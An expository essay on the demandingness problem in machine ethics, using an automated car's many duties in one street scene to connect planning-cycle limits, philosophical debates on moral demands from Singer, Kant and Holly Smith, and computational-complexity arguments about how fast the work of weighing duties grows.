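# The demandingness problem for machine ethics: how many duties an automated driver can take into account

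## The duties in one ordinary driving scene

Machine ethics is the study of how to build artificial agents that behave morally. Its demandingness problem is the worry that such an agent may have more duties than it can take into account in the time it has. A duty, or obligation, is anything that law or morality requires the agent to do or not to do. Automated cars are a common example because they share the road with people, are subject to traffic law as well as ordinary morality, and have to update their decisions several times a second.

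The word "demandingness" comes from an older debate about people, in which philosophers ask whether a moral theory can be mistaken because it requires too much of those who follow it. For example, a duty to give away most of one's income is easy to state and to check, but hard to follow because the person must give up so much, so a lighter duty would help. A car has no income or life plans to give up. Its difficulty is that it has many duties, and although most are easy to keep one at a time, it may not get through them all before it has to act. It needs a shorter list of duties or a faster way to work through them.

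An automated car is following a cyclist on a two-lane street with a solid centre line. Another car is coming the other way, a pedestrian is standing at a crossing a little further on, and an ambulance is approaching from behind with its siren on. No crash is under way and nobody has done anything wrong. At least twelve duties bear on what the car does next. The table marks a duty as "both" if a decent driver would still owe it even if no law required it.

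| | Duty | Kind | What the car has to find out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hit no one | Both | Where everyone nearby will be in the next few seconds |
| 2 | Keep to the speed limit | Legal | The limit on this stretch |
| 3 | Keep a safe gap | Both | The cyclist's distance and speed |
| 4 | Pass the cyclist only with lawful side clearance | Both | The room beside the cyclist, with some allowance for a wobble |
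| 5 | Do not cross the solid line | Legal | The type of line, and any local exception |
| 6 | Yield to the pedestrian | Both | Whether the person means to cross |
| 7 | Yield to the oncoming car | Both | How soon it will arrive |
| 8 | Make way for the ambulance | Both | Whether it is on a call, and where it can get through |
| 9 | Do not obstruct traffic needlessly | Both | Who is waiting behind, and for how long |
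| 10 | Spare the passenger hard braking | Moral | How sharply each plan would slow the car |
| 11 | Get the passenger there in reasonable time | Moral | What the delay matters to this passenger |
| 12 | Do not frighten the cyclist | Moral | How close the car has been, and for how long |

The marks in the table are open to dispute, and so is the list of twelve duties, which is a selection and probably a modest one. Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, interviewed 18 specialists in automated driving about what a car should consider when it plans a manoeuvre. Four of them treated obedience to traffic rules as a moral baseline, which would turn every "legal" in the table into "both". The answers fell into thirteen categories, and some of these, such as emissions and local driving customs,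 have no row in the table. One specialist added a duty not to harm animals.

The law also varies from place to place. The *Convention on Road Traffic* (1968), the treaty through which many states sought uniform traffic rules, leaves room for domestic legislation, which it defines to include local as well as national law. Its preamble gives two aims, easier traffic and safer roads, which conflict as soon as a car moves. One of the interviewed specialists said that a car that put zero risk first might never move.

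Suryana and colleagues then showed their specialists a simpler version of the street, with no pedestrian or ambulance. A car comes up behind a cyclist on a road with double yellow lines, the opposite lane is empty, and the passenger has a meeting to get to. The specialists disagreed about what the car would do and what it should do. Those who expected it to stay behind mostly cited the law and safety. Those who favoured overtaking also cited safety, but they gave more reasons, including efficiency, comfort, the patience of drivers behind, and the stress a cyclist feels when a car follows closely. Only one person, who had a background in law, said outright that the car *should* stay behind. There were only eighteen specialists, found partly through the researchers' own contacts, so their answers cannot settle what the car should do, but they show how many considerations one slow cyclist can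 raise.

The fuller scene is worse because the duties interfere with each other. If the car slows down and edges to the side for the ambulance, the person at the crossing may step out just as the ambulance pulls round, because, as one specialist in the same interviews pointed out, pedestrians take slowing down as an invitation to cross. Checking the plan separately for the ambulance and for the pedestrian would miss this danger.

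### Four steps, many times a second

To track a duty, a car must have the duty on record, recognise that it applies, check a plan against it, and settle any conflict with other duties. It helps to distinguish these steps because a car can fail at any one of them while doing the others well.

To give an automated driver a duty, somebody has to write it into the software as a rule or train the system to behave accordingly. This is harder than copying out a traffic code. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) took a set of proposed obligations for self-driving cars that looked reasonable in ordinary prose, translated them into a formal logic of obligation, and found that they had undesirable consequences.

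Recognising that a duty applies depends partly on perception, such as judging whether the pedestrian is about to cross or is waiting for a friend. It can also depend on a legal rule that requires a measurement. One interviewed specialist said that in the UK a driver may overtake a cyclist who is travelling below 10 miles per hour, and expected the car to do so. On that account, the car may cross the line to pass a cyclist travelling at 13 kilometres per hour (about 8 miles per hour) in the UK but not in another country, and even in the UK the duty not to cross applies again if the cyclist speeds up past 10 miles per hour.

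The next step is to check the plan against the duties. A plan is a path with speeds attached, covering the next few seconds, and some duties are quite easy to express as geometry. In *CARE-Drive*, an experiment on a similar cyclist scene, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) assumed a lane 3 metres wide and a car 1.8 metres wide, which leaves 1.2 metres for the cyclist and the space between them. Where the law requires a metre of clearance or more, the car cannot pass without crossing the line. The safe following gap is also easy to check, since Dutch guidance recommends two seconds, or about 7 metres at the cyclist's speed. Fear is harder to check because no sensor measures it directly. A designer has to pick a stand-in, such as how long the car has been following the cyclist. In the studies that *CARE-Drive* draws on, discomfort begins after roughly 10 to 20 seconds.

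Settling conflicts between duties is the step that philosophers usually discuss, and engineers have working methods for it. The planner in *Receding Horizon Planning with Rule Hierarchies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022) ranks its rules and gives up the lower ones first. In one simulated case it could not both follow its speed rule and stay in its lane, so it broke the speed rule and stopped the car. Stopping seems sensible on an empty road, but it may be about the worst thing to do with an ambulance behind. What the planner does in that case depends on whether its designers included a rule about ambulances and where they ranked it.

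All of this happens within one planning cycle, the interval, often about a tenth of a second, in which an automated car renews its plan. *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026) describes how this works for robots in general. Because planning takes time, the planner starts from where the robot will be a moment later and has to finish before the robot gets there. The robot follows its old plan in the meantime. Existing planners for single robots work in cycles of 0.1 to 1 second.

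Some planners are faster. The research vehicle in *ZeloS* (2025) averaged 37.5 milliseconds per planning cycle while carrying a chain of office onto the stage at a university president's inauguration, and every planning cycle finished on time. Its lower-level controller, which had less than 10 milliseconds, missed its deadline in under 0.3 percent of cycles and then reused its previous answer. Reusing an old answer does little harm on a stage, but it is riskier on a street, where a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers 1.4 metres in a tenth of a second and an old plan does not include a pedestrian who has just stepped out.

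A computer could easily run twelve simple checks on one plan in a tenth of a second, though. The heavier computation comes from comparing many candidate plans and forecasting what everybody else will do under each one. The planner also cannot always consider the duties separately, as the ambulance and the pedestrian show, and twelve duties, each kept or broken, already allow 4,096 combinations. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) describes the question of how much computation moral reasoning requires as largely unexplored.

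*CARE-Drive* gives a rough idea of what happens when a system tries to weigh everything explicitly. The researchers gave the cyclist scene to three models of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which can read images as well as text. When given no reasons, the models never overtook in 30 runs of each set-up. When the researchers added all thirteen categories of reasons from the interviews, with physical safety always first, the models began to overtake in most set-ups. In the follow-up tests, the largest model took an average of about 4 to 20 seconds to answer.

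In the version with an oncoming car, 8.5 seconds from collision at the moment of passing, the researchers told the model to explore the two options as separate branches of reasoning. With no limit on its explanation, it chose to overtake in 93 percent of runs, after an average of 19.6 seconds. When it had to keep the explanation to a few sentences, it answered in 5.6 seconds and never overtook. The longer answer would probably have arrived after the oncoming car had gone by. The time allowed for weighing the reasons may also have changed the decision as well as delayed it. With an empty road, however, short explanations led to more overtaking than long ones.

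These were general-purpose models, already behind the newest ones when the experiment ran, and a purpose-built planner would be far quicker, so the test is weak evidence of the best possible speed. It matters more that some simpler rule has to drive while the car waits for the model's answer. When Suryana and colleagues put the model into a driving simulator, they programmed the car to keep following the cyclist during that wait.

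### Crossings and crashes

Most writing on the ethics of automated cars starts with accidents instead of ordinary driving. Basl and Behrends write in *Why Everyone Has It Wrong About the Ethics of Autonomous Vehicles* that the question of how to program cars for accidents, and trolley cases in particular, dominates both public and academic discussion. In the original thought experiment, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. In the car version, a car that cannot stop in time must hit either a pedestrian or a wall, and hitting the wall kills the passenger.

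The writer of a crash dilemma has already chosen which duties matter, stipulated that they apply, and fixed what each of the two options would cause. Because the collision is certain, the speed limit, the solid line and the passenger's comfort are no longer considered. The reader has only one conflict to settle and unlimited time to settle it. Crash dilemmas therefore hide the problem of how many duties a driver has to take into account. *Machine Ethics and Automated Vehicles* (2020) makes the related criticism that most research into morality deals with single choices and known outcomes, while a real driver faces uncertain outcomes and several layers of choice.

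Dilemmas have some value, because stripping a case down lets a philosopher see one moral difference clearly. The rarity of such crashes is a weak objection, since a large fleet will eventually meet rare events and its cars will respond in some way. The problem is using the stripped-down case as a model of the whole driving task. LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that researchers misapply the thought experiment when they use trolley-style problems to validate a car's decision-making. A program could give an acceptable answer to every such problem without ever having to detect an ambulance. Goodall (2016), in *Away from Trolley Problems and Toward Risk Management*, fears that the trolley problem could marginalise the whole field if the public comes to see it as the only ethical question. Manufacturers seem to frame things differently. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are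 Not Ready Yet* (2023) reports that Martinho and colleagues found no mention of trolley problems in the companies' own documents, but plenty about "edge cases".

Johannes Himmelreich, a philosopher who worked with engineers at Stanford's Center for Automotive Research, argues for looking at ordinary traffic. He had expected to discuss whose life a car should save, but the lab meetings were about how a car should approach a crosswalk, which he had thought was an easy question. His *Why mundane situations are more complex for self-driving cars* gives two reasons why it is not. First, things that people do without thinking, such as guessing whether someone at the kerb wants to cross, are often hard to engineer. Second, a choice about driving style that would hardly matter in one human driver becomes a general rule when every car runs the same software.

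Himmelreich uses speed as an example. Any car going faster than walking pace may be unable to stop for a child who runs out at the last second, yet nobody wants all traffic to move at walking pace. Somebody therefore has to decide how much risk to accept in exchange for mobility, and that decision applies at every crossing the fleet drives through. Copying human drivers would not avoid this problem. He cites research in Portland in which twice as many cars passed black pedestrians as white pedestrians before they could cross, and black pedestrians waited a third longer.

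Himmelreich argues that everyday driving matters morally, and he is mainly concerned with trade-offs between values such as safety and mobility. He does not count duties, but a count follows fairly directly from the scene he chooses. At an ordinary crossing, there is no emergency to override any duty, so a car that slows for the pedestrian must still take into account its duties to the cyclist in front, the passenger on board and the ambulance behind. It has about a tenth of a second to do this before its next plan is due.

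## When morality asks too much of a person

Philosophers who say that morality is too demanding usually mean that it requires a person to give up too much, such as money or freedom. A smaller literature deals with how many duties a person has and how hard she must think to work out what they require. A theory can be demanding in one way without being demanding in the other. A thousand small courtesies, for example, each require almost no sacrifice but together leave little time for anything else.

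### Famine relief and the complaint about cost

Much of the debate about how much a person must give up for others goes back to Peter Singer's *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, published in 1972. Singer assumes that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He argues that if we can prevent something bad "without thereby sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance", we ought to do it. Someone who passes a shallow pond and sees a child drowning should wade in, even if it ruins their clothes. For Singer it makes no difference if the child is thousands of miles away, or if millions of other people could help too. New clothes matter much less than a life, so by this reasoning a well-off person should send the money to famine relief instead of buying them, and should apply the same test to each later purchase.

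*Study Guide: Peter Singer's Famine, Affluence, and Morality* presents the argument with a weaker principle, which requires us to give up only things that have no moral significance. Even these small sacrifices add up. Tanyi, in *Moral Demands and Ethical Theory*, discusses someone who could spend a pound on chocolate or give it to a charity that saves children from a painful illness. Giving the pound obviously does more good. She faces the same choice with the next pound, and if she gives every time, she ends up very poor. Under the weaker principle she may stop once her total loss becomes significant, but only if she can count her earlier sacrifices along with the present one.

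Consequentialism is the view that only consequences make an act right or wrong. If we add that the right act is the one with the best consequences, Singer's conclusion follows easily. Utilitarianism, the best-known version, measures consequences by well-being. Sobel, in *Understanding the Demandingness Objection*, uses Harriet Tubman to show how high a standard this is. Tubman escaped from slavery and went back to Maryland between 13 and 19 times, at great risk to herself, to bring out between 70 and 300 people. She could probably have made one more trip. If anything short of the best is wrong, she acted wrongly by not making it, which is hard to believe.

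The demandingness objection turns this reaction into an argument. As Tanyi reconstructs it, the objection combines two claims, that consequentialism makes excessive demands and that an adequate morality does not, and concludes that we should reject consequentialism. The difficult step is from "this asks too much" to "this is not required", because people may call a duty too demanding when their real complaint is something else, such as that the cause is unimportant. Saunders, Slater and Sticker (2025), in *Kant and Overdemandingness II*, use four conditions from the philosopher Brian McElwee to isolate the pure form of the objection:

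1. Moral considerations count in favour of the act.
2. They are important enough to create an obligation.
3. No other reasons, moral or non-moral, outweigh them.
4. The act is still not obligatory, because of what it would cost the agent.

A case that meets both of the last two conditions is hard to find, because a burden large enough to cancel a duty looks very much like a reason that outweighs it.

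Bernard Williams made a slightly different complaint in his 1973 critique of utilitarianism, which people often cite as the start of this debate. In his best-known example, Jim arrives in a South American town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty people. The captain offers to let nineteen of them go if Jim shoots one. If Jim refuses, all twenty die. A utilitarian has to conclude that Jim should shoot. Williams objected that utilitarianism makes Jim as responsible for the killings he fails to prevent as for the one he carries out. He also objected that it requires people to set aside the commitments they have built their lives on whenever doing so would produce more good overall, which he called an attack on their integrity.

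Tanyi argues that Williams's objection is separate from the complaint that morality demands too much. A theory that asked for very little money or time could still make people treat their deepest projects as items in a sum, so reducing a theory's demands may do nothing to meet the objection. A consequentialist could also find an answer to Williams without asking less of anyone.

### Whether morality may ask this much

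Samuel Scheffler tried to lower the demands of consequentialism while keeping much of its structure. He proposed that people may give their own interests extra weight, multiplying them by some number before adding everyone's interests together. If the number is 10, a sacrifice that would lower Ann's well-being by 5 units counts as a loss of 50. She may then refuse to make it if it would bring a stranger 40 units, but not if it would bring the stranger 60.

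Shelly Kagan objected that the same arithmetic allows Ann to do harm. If she could gain 5 units by making the stranger lose 40, the weighted total would again favour her, and hardly anyone thinks she may do that. Scheffler could add a rule against harming people, but he would need a separate reason for it. Ann's loss cannot be the reason, because it is the same 5 units in both cases. Sobel reports in *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection* that Scheffler answered by looking for ways for a consequentialist to put special stress on the harms people cause. Sobel judges that this did not rebut the general criticism.

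Kagan accepted that morality demands a great deal. He pointed out that ordinary morality already does so in some cases. A person must not kill a disliked uncle, however rich it would make them, and nobody complains that this is too demanding. Robert Goodin added in 2009 that a morality can demand too little as well as too much, so a critic needs some account of the right amount. Liam Murphy thinks the real fault of consequentialism is unfairness, because it makes people who do their share also take on what others have left undone.

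One can also accept the heavy demands but deny that people must always meet them. *The Division of Normativity and a Defence of Demanding Moral Theories* treats morality as one source of reasons among several, alongside prudence, friendship, law and hiking. The last comes from Singer's example of Helen, who accepts that she has no moral justification for spending money on trips to the mountains while others are in need, but goes anyway and does not think herself irrational. In her essay on moral saints, Susan Wolf similarly held that a person who was as good as possible would be admirable, but that it is not especially reasonable or healthy to want to become one.

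This defence conflicts with moral rationalism, the view that morality can only require what a person has decisive reason to do, all things considered. Rationalists argue that to blame Helen is partly to claim that she should have stayed at home, whatever her other reasons were, so she is not to blame if her reasons for going were good enough. *The Division of Normativity* replies that blame comes in different kinds, as reasons do, and that Helen can be morally to blame for something that was sensible overall. The reply is consistent, but someone who accepts it can no longer decide whether to do an act just by learning that morality requires it.

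Sobel's earlier paper, *The Impotence of the Demandingness Objection*, gives a different argument against the objection. Joe has two healthy kidneys and could live a decent but reduced life with one. Sally will die unless she gets one of them. A consequentialist theory requires Joe to give her a kidney, and the objection is that this is too much to require of him. But a theory that allows him to keep it allows Sally to die, and her loss is greater than his would have been. If only the size of the loss mattered, Sally would have the stronger complaint.

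People who use the demandingness objection to defend Joe do not count Sally's loss as a demand on her. Sobel concludes that they must already believe that the losses a theory requires someone to bear matter more than the losses it allows someone to suffer. Anyone who believes this has already rejected consequentialism, so the objection cannot justify rejecting it. A defender might answer that one kidney is a bad example, and that the problem is how much consequentialism would take from Joe over a lifetime. Sobel replies that people in Sally's position also lose more over a lifetime if nobody has to help them, and that people who make the objection still leave those losses out.

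This seems right as an argument against treating the sacrifices consequentialism demands as its basic fault, but it does not show that Joe must give up his kidney. Sobel allows that the feeling of being asked too much may point to another fault in the theory, such as ignoring the difference between causing harm and allowing it. His later paper also mentions a possible reason to give special attention to what Joe would lose. If morality must always give the person who has to act a strong reason to comply, then Joe's loss has a role that Sally's does not, because Joe is the one who needs the reason. Someone who defends Helen's hiking trips by rejecting moral rationalism would find it hard to use this argument.

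### Counting demands across possible worlds

A moral theory can require more of people in some circumstances than in others, so it is not obvious which circumstances to use when measuring how demanding it is. *Moral Demandingness and Modal Demandingness* (York, 2024) describes a village in which people have agreed to take turns keeping watch at night. A guard who sees attackers must blow a horn, which warns the village but draws the attackers towards her. The danger does not excuse her from blowing it, since she agreed to the risk and has slept safely on other nights because her neighbours took it. A reasonable duty can therefore lead to the death of the person who fulfils it.

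A defender of the cost objection could say that the duty is still undemanding in general because attacks are rare. York then changes the example so that attackers come every few nights. The guard's duty seems just as binding, even though it is now very demanding in general.

York looks at other possible worlds because a moral theory is supposed to hold whatever the circumstances. Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century utilitarian, suggested that utilitarianism was not so demanding because people could do fairly little to help others. Even if he was right at the time, it would be strange if utilitarianism had been true then and became false when faster news and transport made it easier to help. York therefore thinks the most reasonable version of the cost objection is that, in too many possible worlds, obeying a theory generally requires too much sacrifice.

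A person who rejects consequentialism because it demands too much sacrifice in some possible world has to show that her own morality never does. Nobody can check this, because there seem to be infinitely many possible worlds. Limiting the test to worlds much like ours helps only a little. Prosperous parents in peacetime can look after their children with fairly little sacrifice, but parents in a famine or a war may have to risk everything to do it. York concludes that no fixed limit on sacrifice can work, and that a sensible objection has to compare the sacrifice an act requires with the reasons for doing it.

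The examples of the guards and the parents probably support this conclusion better than the possible worlds do, because they already show that people accept very demanding duties when the reasons are good enough. A critic could fairly answer that the guard made an agreement and that parents have a special tie to their children, while Singer's donor has neither. But this objection is about reasons, so it fits York's conclusion quite well.

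### A duty at every step

A moral theory can also be demanding because of how it requires people to make decisions. Van Ackeren and Sticker (2014), in *Kant and Moral Demandingness*, include this in a list of demanding features taken from Scheffler. A theory has this feature if it requires a complex or intellectually difficult procedure and rules out simpler ones, such as following intuition or local custom. Scheffler also argues that no actions are exempt from moral assessment.

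In his late work on virtue, Immanuel Kant describes a "fantastically virtuous" person who treats nothing as morally indifferent and "strews all his steps with duties, as with traps". This person worries about whether to eat fish or meat and drink beer or wine, even when either choice agrees with him. Kant thought that allowing such pettiness into ethics would turn the rule of virtue into a tyranny.

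Each choice that troubles this man requires almost no sacrifice, but his difficulty is that there are so many of them. On Kant's view he has no duties about these choices, but he may still have to think about some of them, because the choice between two dishes is morally indifferent only if both agree with him. If the fish would make him ill, he might have a duty to himself to avoid it. And if Scheffler is right that every action is open to moral assessment, a person with no duty about dinner may still need some way of knowing that she has none.

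Kant's own method requires fairly little thinking. A person asks whether she could accept the policy she is acting on, which Kant calls her maxim, as a law for everyone. He believed that any rational person can do this quickly and without error. Because she tests a general policy instead of each act, she can keep following a policy that has passed and needs to think again only in unfamiliar situations. Van Ackeren and Sticker note that this is much less work than long and frequent calculations of expected outcomes. Derek Parfit thought that Kant overstated how obvious our duties are, and some of Kant's own examples support Parfit's view.

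In one of Kant's examples, a man is looking after some money for an owner who has died. The man is in great need and has a family to support, while the heirs are rich and wasteful and do not know that the money exists. Kant thinks that even a child of eight or nine would see that keeping the money is wrong. The duty to return it is a perfect duty, which specifies an act that we must perform or avoid whatever the circumstances. An imperfect duty, such as the duty to help others, gives us a goal but leaves some freedom about when and how to pursue it.

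Most writers who ask whether Kant's ethics is too demanding look at the duty to help others, because it resembles Singer's. Kantians usually answer that the freedom built into imperfect duties keeps them manageable, or that the various duties limit one another. In *Kant and Overdemandingness I*, Saunders, Slater and Sticker (2024) doubt that either answer works. Katja Vogt, who favours the idea that duties limit one another, acknowledges that if only a duty can limit a duty, duty may seem to structure a person's whole life, which is uncomfortably close to the man with the traps.

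Van Ackeren and Sticker argue that perfect duties are the more pressing source of demands. Kant holds that self-interest gives us no reason at all to break a perfect duty. He also works out what our duties are without considering how much we would lose by fulfilling them. Together these views mean that a single duty on a single occasion can require someone to give up everything. In one of Kant's examples, a ruler threatens to hang a man unless he gives false evidence against an innocent person, and the man must refuse and accept death.

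This argument concerns how much a person must give up, and it does not depend on how many duties they have. It still has some bearing on number, because a person may not put off a perfect duty until they have more time. However, most perfect duties are duties not to do something, and a person can keep many of those at once without thinking about them.

Saunders and colleagues reply that Kant's hard cases show a different fault. They think the man facing the gallows must refuse, so his duty is not excessive. In their variant, a tyrant threatens to take everything a person owns unless she lies about the colour of her left sock to people who do not care. They think she may lie, because her losses outweigh the reasons for telling the truth. Kant has to treat the two lies alike, since he has no account of which goods matter and how much. Adding such an account would solve the sock case but might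 bring back the problem of famine relief, because if freedom or rational agency is a good we should protect, millions of people need help protecting theirs.

Kant's readers also disagree about whether a person's limits reduce her duties. *Autonomy, progress and virtue* (2018) defends Kant on the ground that "ought" is limited by "can" and that how much virtue we can realistically expect varies from person to person. Van Ackeren and Sticker read him as holding that a person's duty does not depend on her actual ability to do it. These readings conflict only if the limits are supposed to change the duty itself, rather than just what we can expect of someone.

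### What makes an act right and how to decide

Utilitarians find it harder than Kant to explain how anyone could think fast enough. John Stuart Mill discussed the complaint that people have no time before acting to work out how an act will affect general happiness. He answered that humanity has had its whole past to learn what kinds of act tend to help or harm. Sailors similarly rely on astronomy, but they take an almanac of star positions that someone has already calculated, so they do not have to calculate them during the voyage.

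Mill's answer depends on a distinction that R. Eugene Bales set out clearly in 1971. A standard of rightness is what makes an act right or wrong, whether or not anyone can work it out in time. A decision procedure is the method a person uses to choose. Utilitarianism can be true as a standard even if using it as a procedure would be a mistake. A person who stands beside the pond calculating the total effects of a rescue will let the child drown. That result is bad by the utilitarian standard, so the standard gives her a reason to use a quicker method.

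R. M. Hare developed the same idea into a two-level theory. At the intuitive level, people follow fairly simple principles, such as keeping promises and telling the truth, which they have learned well enough to apply without much thought. At the critical level, they work out which principles it would be best to have and what to do when two of them conflict. Hare imagined an archangel with unlimited powers of thought and no bias, who could do everything at the critical level, and a "prole" who could do no critical thinking at all. Real people are somewhere in between, thinking critically when they have time and otherwise relying on the principles they have already worked out.

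Williams thought this was psychologically unstable. It is difficult to value loyalty for its own sake on most days while believing, in reflective moments, that it is only a useful device. Knowing when to move from one level to the other is also difficult in practice. A person has to recognise that a case is unusual before she can decide to think harder about it, and she has to do that with the quick habits she is supposed to be questioning.

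Separating the moral standard from the procedure people use to make decisions does less to answer the complaint that morality demands too much sacrifice. It can save people a great deal of thought, but it doesn't reduce what the standard requires them to give up. Sobel lists it first among thirteen standard replies to the demandingness objection. Tubman did not have to keep the total well-being of the world in mind on her journeys, and a utilitarian need not want her to have done so. But the standard still counts it as wrong that she did not make another trip.

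### Whether people must be able to use a moral theory

Holly Smith's book *Making Morality Work* (2018) examines what she calls the Usability Demand, the claim that a moral theory is acceptable only if people can use it to decide what to do. Peter Graham's review of the book (2019) lists four reasons she finds for the claim. First, being usable may be part of the idea of morality. Second, justice may require that everyone, however badly informed, can live a successful moral life. Third, a usable morality may make society better off. Fourth, a usable morality may be the only kind that leads people to act as the theory considers best.

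Smith defines usability quite strictly. A person can use a principle, in what she calls the core sense, if four things are true:

1. The principle prescribes acts that have a certain feature.
2. The person believes that there is some act she could perform.
3. She believes that this act would have the feature.
4. If she wanted guidance from the principle, these beliefs would lead her to conclude that it prescribes the act.

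A person can use a moral principle in the core sense if she can reach a decision with it. To use it in the extended sense, she must also have true beliefs about what she can do and about whether the act has the feature the principle requires. Suppose a nurse wants to give a patient the right drug but picks up a mislabeled bottle. She can use the principle "give the right drug" in the core sense but not in the extended sense, because her false belief about the bottle leads her to the wrong decision.

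For errors like this, Smith favours what she calls the austere response, which keeps the theory as it is and locates the fault in the agent's knowledge. No plausible theory could be immune to every false belief. Adding a simpler rule for people who might be mistaken does not help, since they can rarely know which rule would correct their mistakes. The nurse has acted wrongly, but her ignorance excuses her. Smith thinks that suitable excuses can make a blameless life possible for everyone, and that this is enough to satisfy the concern about justice.

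Uncertainty is harder, because an uncertain person lacks the beliefs the definition requires. Smith's example is an employee who is fairly confident, but not sure, that opening a safe is part of her job. On Smith's definition, she cannot use a principle that tells her to do her job, even in the core sense of "use". To help people in this position, Smith gives morality two tiers. The upper tier is the standard of rightness. The lower tier is a ranked series of decision guides, and a person should follow the highest-ranked guide she can use.

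The top guide repeats the standard. Under the next, the agent weighs how right or wrong each act might be by how likely it is to be so, and chooses the act with the best expected result. Further guides require less and less information, and the last one permits everything. Smith needs a series because she wants people to have a usable guide on every occasion, and no single guide is always usable. For instance, someone who cannot put even rough probabilities on the outcomes cannot use the guide about expected results.

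Smith's definition also seems to cover a person who has all the facts but too little time to work through them. Until she finishes, she does not believe that any particular act has the feature the principle requires, so she is no better off than someone who lacks the facts. She could still follow a lower guide that needs less thought.

Graham doubts that the series can guide people in practice. A complete series might contain infinitely many guides, and real people could hardly understand it, let alone use it. People may also be uncertain about how to rank the guides. Smith answers with rules for ranking the guides, then rules for ranking those rules, and so on until the person reaches a level at which she is no longer uncertain. Smith admits that someone whose uncertainty never ends gets no guidance, but she does not expect this to happen often. Graham expects it to happen often, because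 people usually become less certain as questions become more abstract, and Graham's expectation seems more realistic.

Graham also thinks Smith's definition is too strict. Suppose that pressing a button has a 50 percent chance of making people better off and a 50 percent chance of doing nothing. A utilitarian who presses it for that reason has surely used utilitarianism to decide, even though she was uncertain of the result. Graham infers that a better definition would let people use ordinary moral theories when they are uncertain, and that the austere response would then work for uncertainty as well as error, so Smith would no longer need the lower tier.

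But the button is an easy case, because pressing it cannot make things worse. Frank Jackson's example of a doctor with three drugs is harder. The first drug will relieve the patient's condition but not cure it. One of the other two would cure him and the other would kill him, but the doctor cannot tell which is which. She should obviously prescribe the first drug. Yet she knows that it is not the best, so a theory that requires her to do whatever is actually best rules out the only sensible choice. Smith can direct her to a lower guide that takes the risks into account. If Graham applies the austere response to a theory that requires the best act, he has to accept that the doctor acts wrongly when she prescribes the first drug, although nobody should blame her.

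## The view that no machine can honour every duty

A person who runs out of time to think can fall back on one of Smith's simpler decision guides. Several researchers in machine ethics doubt that faster computers will do much to solve the same problem for machines. They argue that the work of finding the right act grows so fast with the number of possible acts and people that no computer could always finish it in time. One of them argues that a machine that has learned its own moral principles might never finish at all.

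Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, makes the fullest case for this view in *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics*. He uses complexity theory, which measures how the time or memory needed to solve a problem grows with the problem's size. It measures time in computing steps instead of seconds, so its results apply to old and new machines alike.

### Why speed helps so little

Stenseke explains the idea with a salad bar. A customer who gives each ingredient a score can walk along the bar once and take everything that scores well, which takes 1,000 looks for 1,000 ingredients. But ingredients that taste good separately can be horrible together, as Stenseke thinks sun-dried tomatoes and pineapple are. If any combination can be a surprise, a customer who wants the best salad has to consider every combination. Three ingredients give seven possible salads, and n ingredients give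 2ⁿ − 1. With 30 ingredients there are 1,073,741,823 salads, so a customer who imagined one a second would need about 34 years.

Scoring the ingredients separately takes polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size n, such as n² or n³. Trying every salad takes exponential time, because each new ingredient doubles the number of salads. A customer who could imagine a billion salads a second would finish the 30-ingredient bar in about a second, but 50 ingredients would take 13 days and 60 would take about 37 years. (Stenseke's paper has 37 billion years, apparently by a slip.) A customer a thousand times faster could handle only about ten more ingredients in the same time.

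Computer scientists usually call a problem intractable if a computer could solve it in principle but no method solves it in polynomial time. They can seldom prove this, so they often show instead that a problem is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a "yes" can be checked quickly, given the right evidence. For example, it may be hard to find numbers on a long list that add up to zero, but anyone can check a proposed set by adding it up. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would also give a fast method for every problem in NP. Nobody has found a fast method for any NP-hard problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

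Stenseke classes the search for the best salad as NP-hard. The example is extreme because any combination can taste quite unlike its parts. If only pairs of ingredients could clash, a customer at a 30-ingredient bar could learn every clash by trying all 435 pairs. But choosing the best salad with that knowledge can still be NP-hard.

The same growth appears when Stenseke replaces ingredients with actions. He gives the agent an imaginary oracle that instantly reports how good the outcome of any action would be. Finding the best single action out of n takes n questions. If the agent has to judge each outcome by several values, such as pleasure, fairness and trust, the number of questions is n times the number of values. Plans of up to two actions take roughly n² questions. When a plan may include any number of the actions, there are 2ⁿ − 1 combinations, and more if the order matters. Four actions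 make 15 combinations or 64 ordered plans, and ten make 1,023 or 9,864,100. A real agent has no oracle, so it also has to work out what each plan would lead to.

### Where the work multiplies in traffic

A long list of duties does not by itself cause this growth. Checking n possible acts against m duties takes n times m checks. Five manoeuvres and the twelve duties in the street scene require 60 checks, and doubling the number of duties would require 120.

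The number of checks rises when the car plans ahead and other road users can act in different ways. Suppose the car chooses one of five manoeuvres in each of the next 8 seconds, and each check takes a microsecond. The cyclist, the pedestrian and the ambulance driver can each do one of three things, which makes 27 combinations, while the oncoming car keeps going. These figures are illustrative and do not describe a real planner.

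| What the car considers | Checks | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five manoeuvres for the next second | 60 | 60 microseconds |
| All 390,625 plans for the next 8 seconds | 4,687,500 | 4.7 seconds |
| The same plans against 27 combinations of other people's behaviour | 126,562,500 | About 127 seconds |
| The same plans, if the other three can change their behaviour every second | About 1.3 × 10¹⁸ | About 42,000 years |

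A planning cycle of a tenth of a second leaves time for 100,000 checks. A thirteenth duty would increase the number of checks in each row by about 8 percent. Planning one second further ahead would multiply the number by five in the second and third rows and by 135 in the last row.

The table also requires information about what the others might do. A program can estimate how likely each possibility is with a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events make others more or less probable. If the network can have any shape, calculating exact probabilities is NP-hard, and so is guaranteeing a good approximation. Simple networks make the calculation much easier, but they may leave out something that matters on the road.

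People also react to the car. The pedestrian's decision depends on what she thinks the car will do, so the car's decision depends on its prediction of what she thinks. Stenseke describes a method for reasoning about such nested beliefs that would have to solve 256 planning problems if it considered four models of the other agent at each of four levels. Each of those problems is intractable in general. But a car may not need so many levels. Stenseke cites an analysis of many experimental games which found that people reason an average of about 1.5 levels deep, and studies in which computer agents gained little from reasoning beyond two levels in some games.

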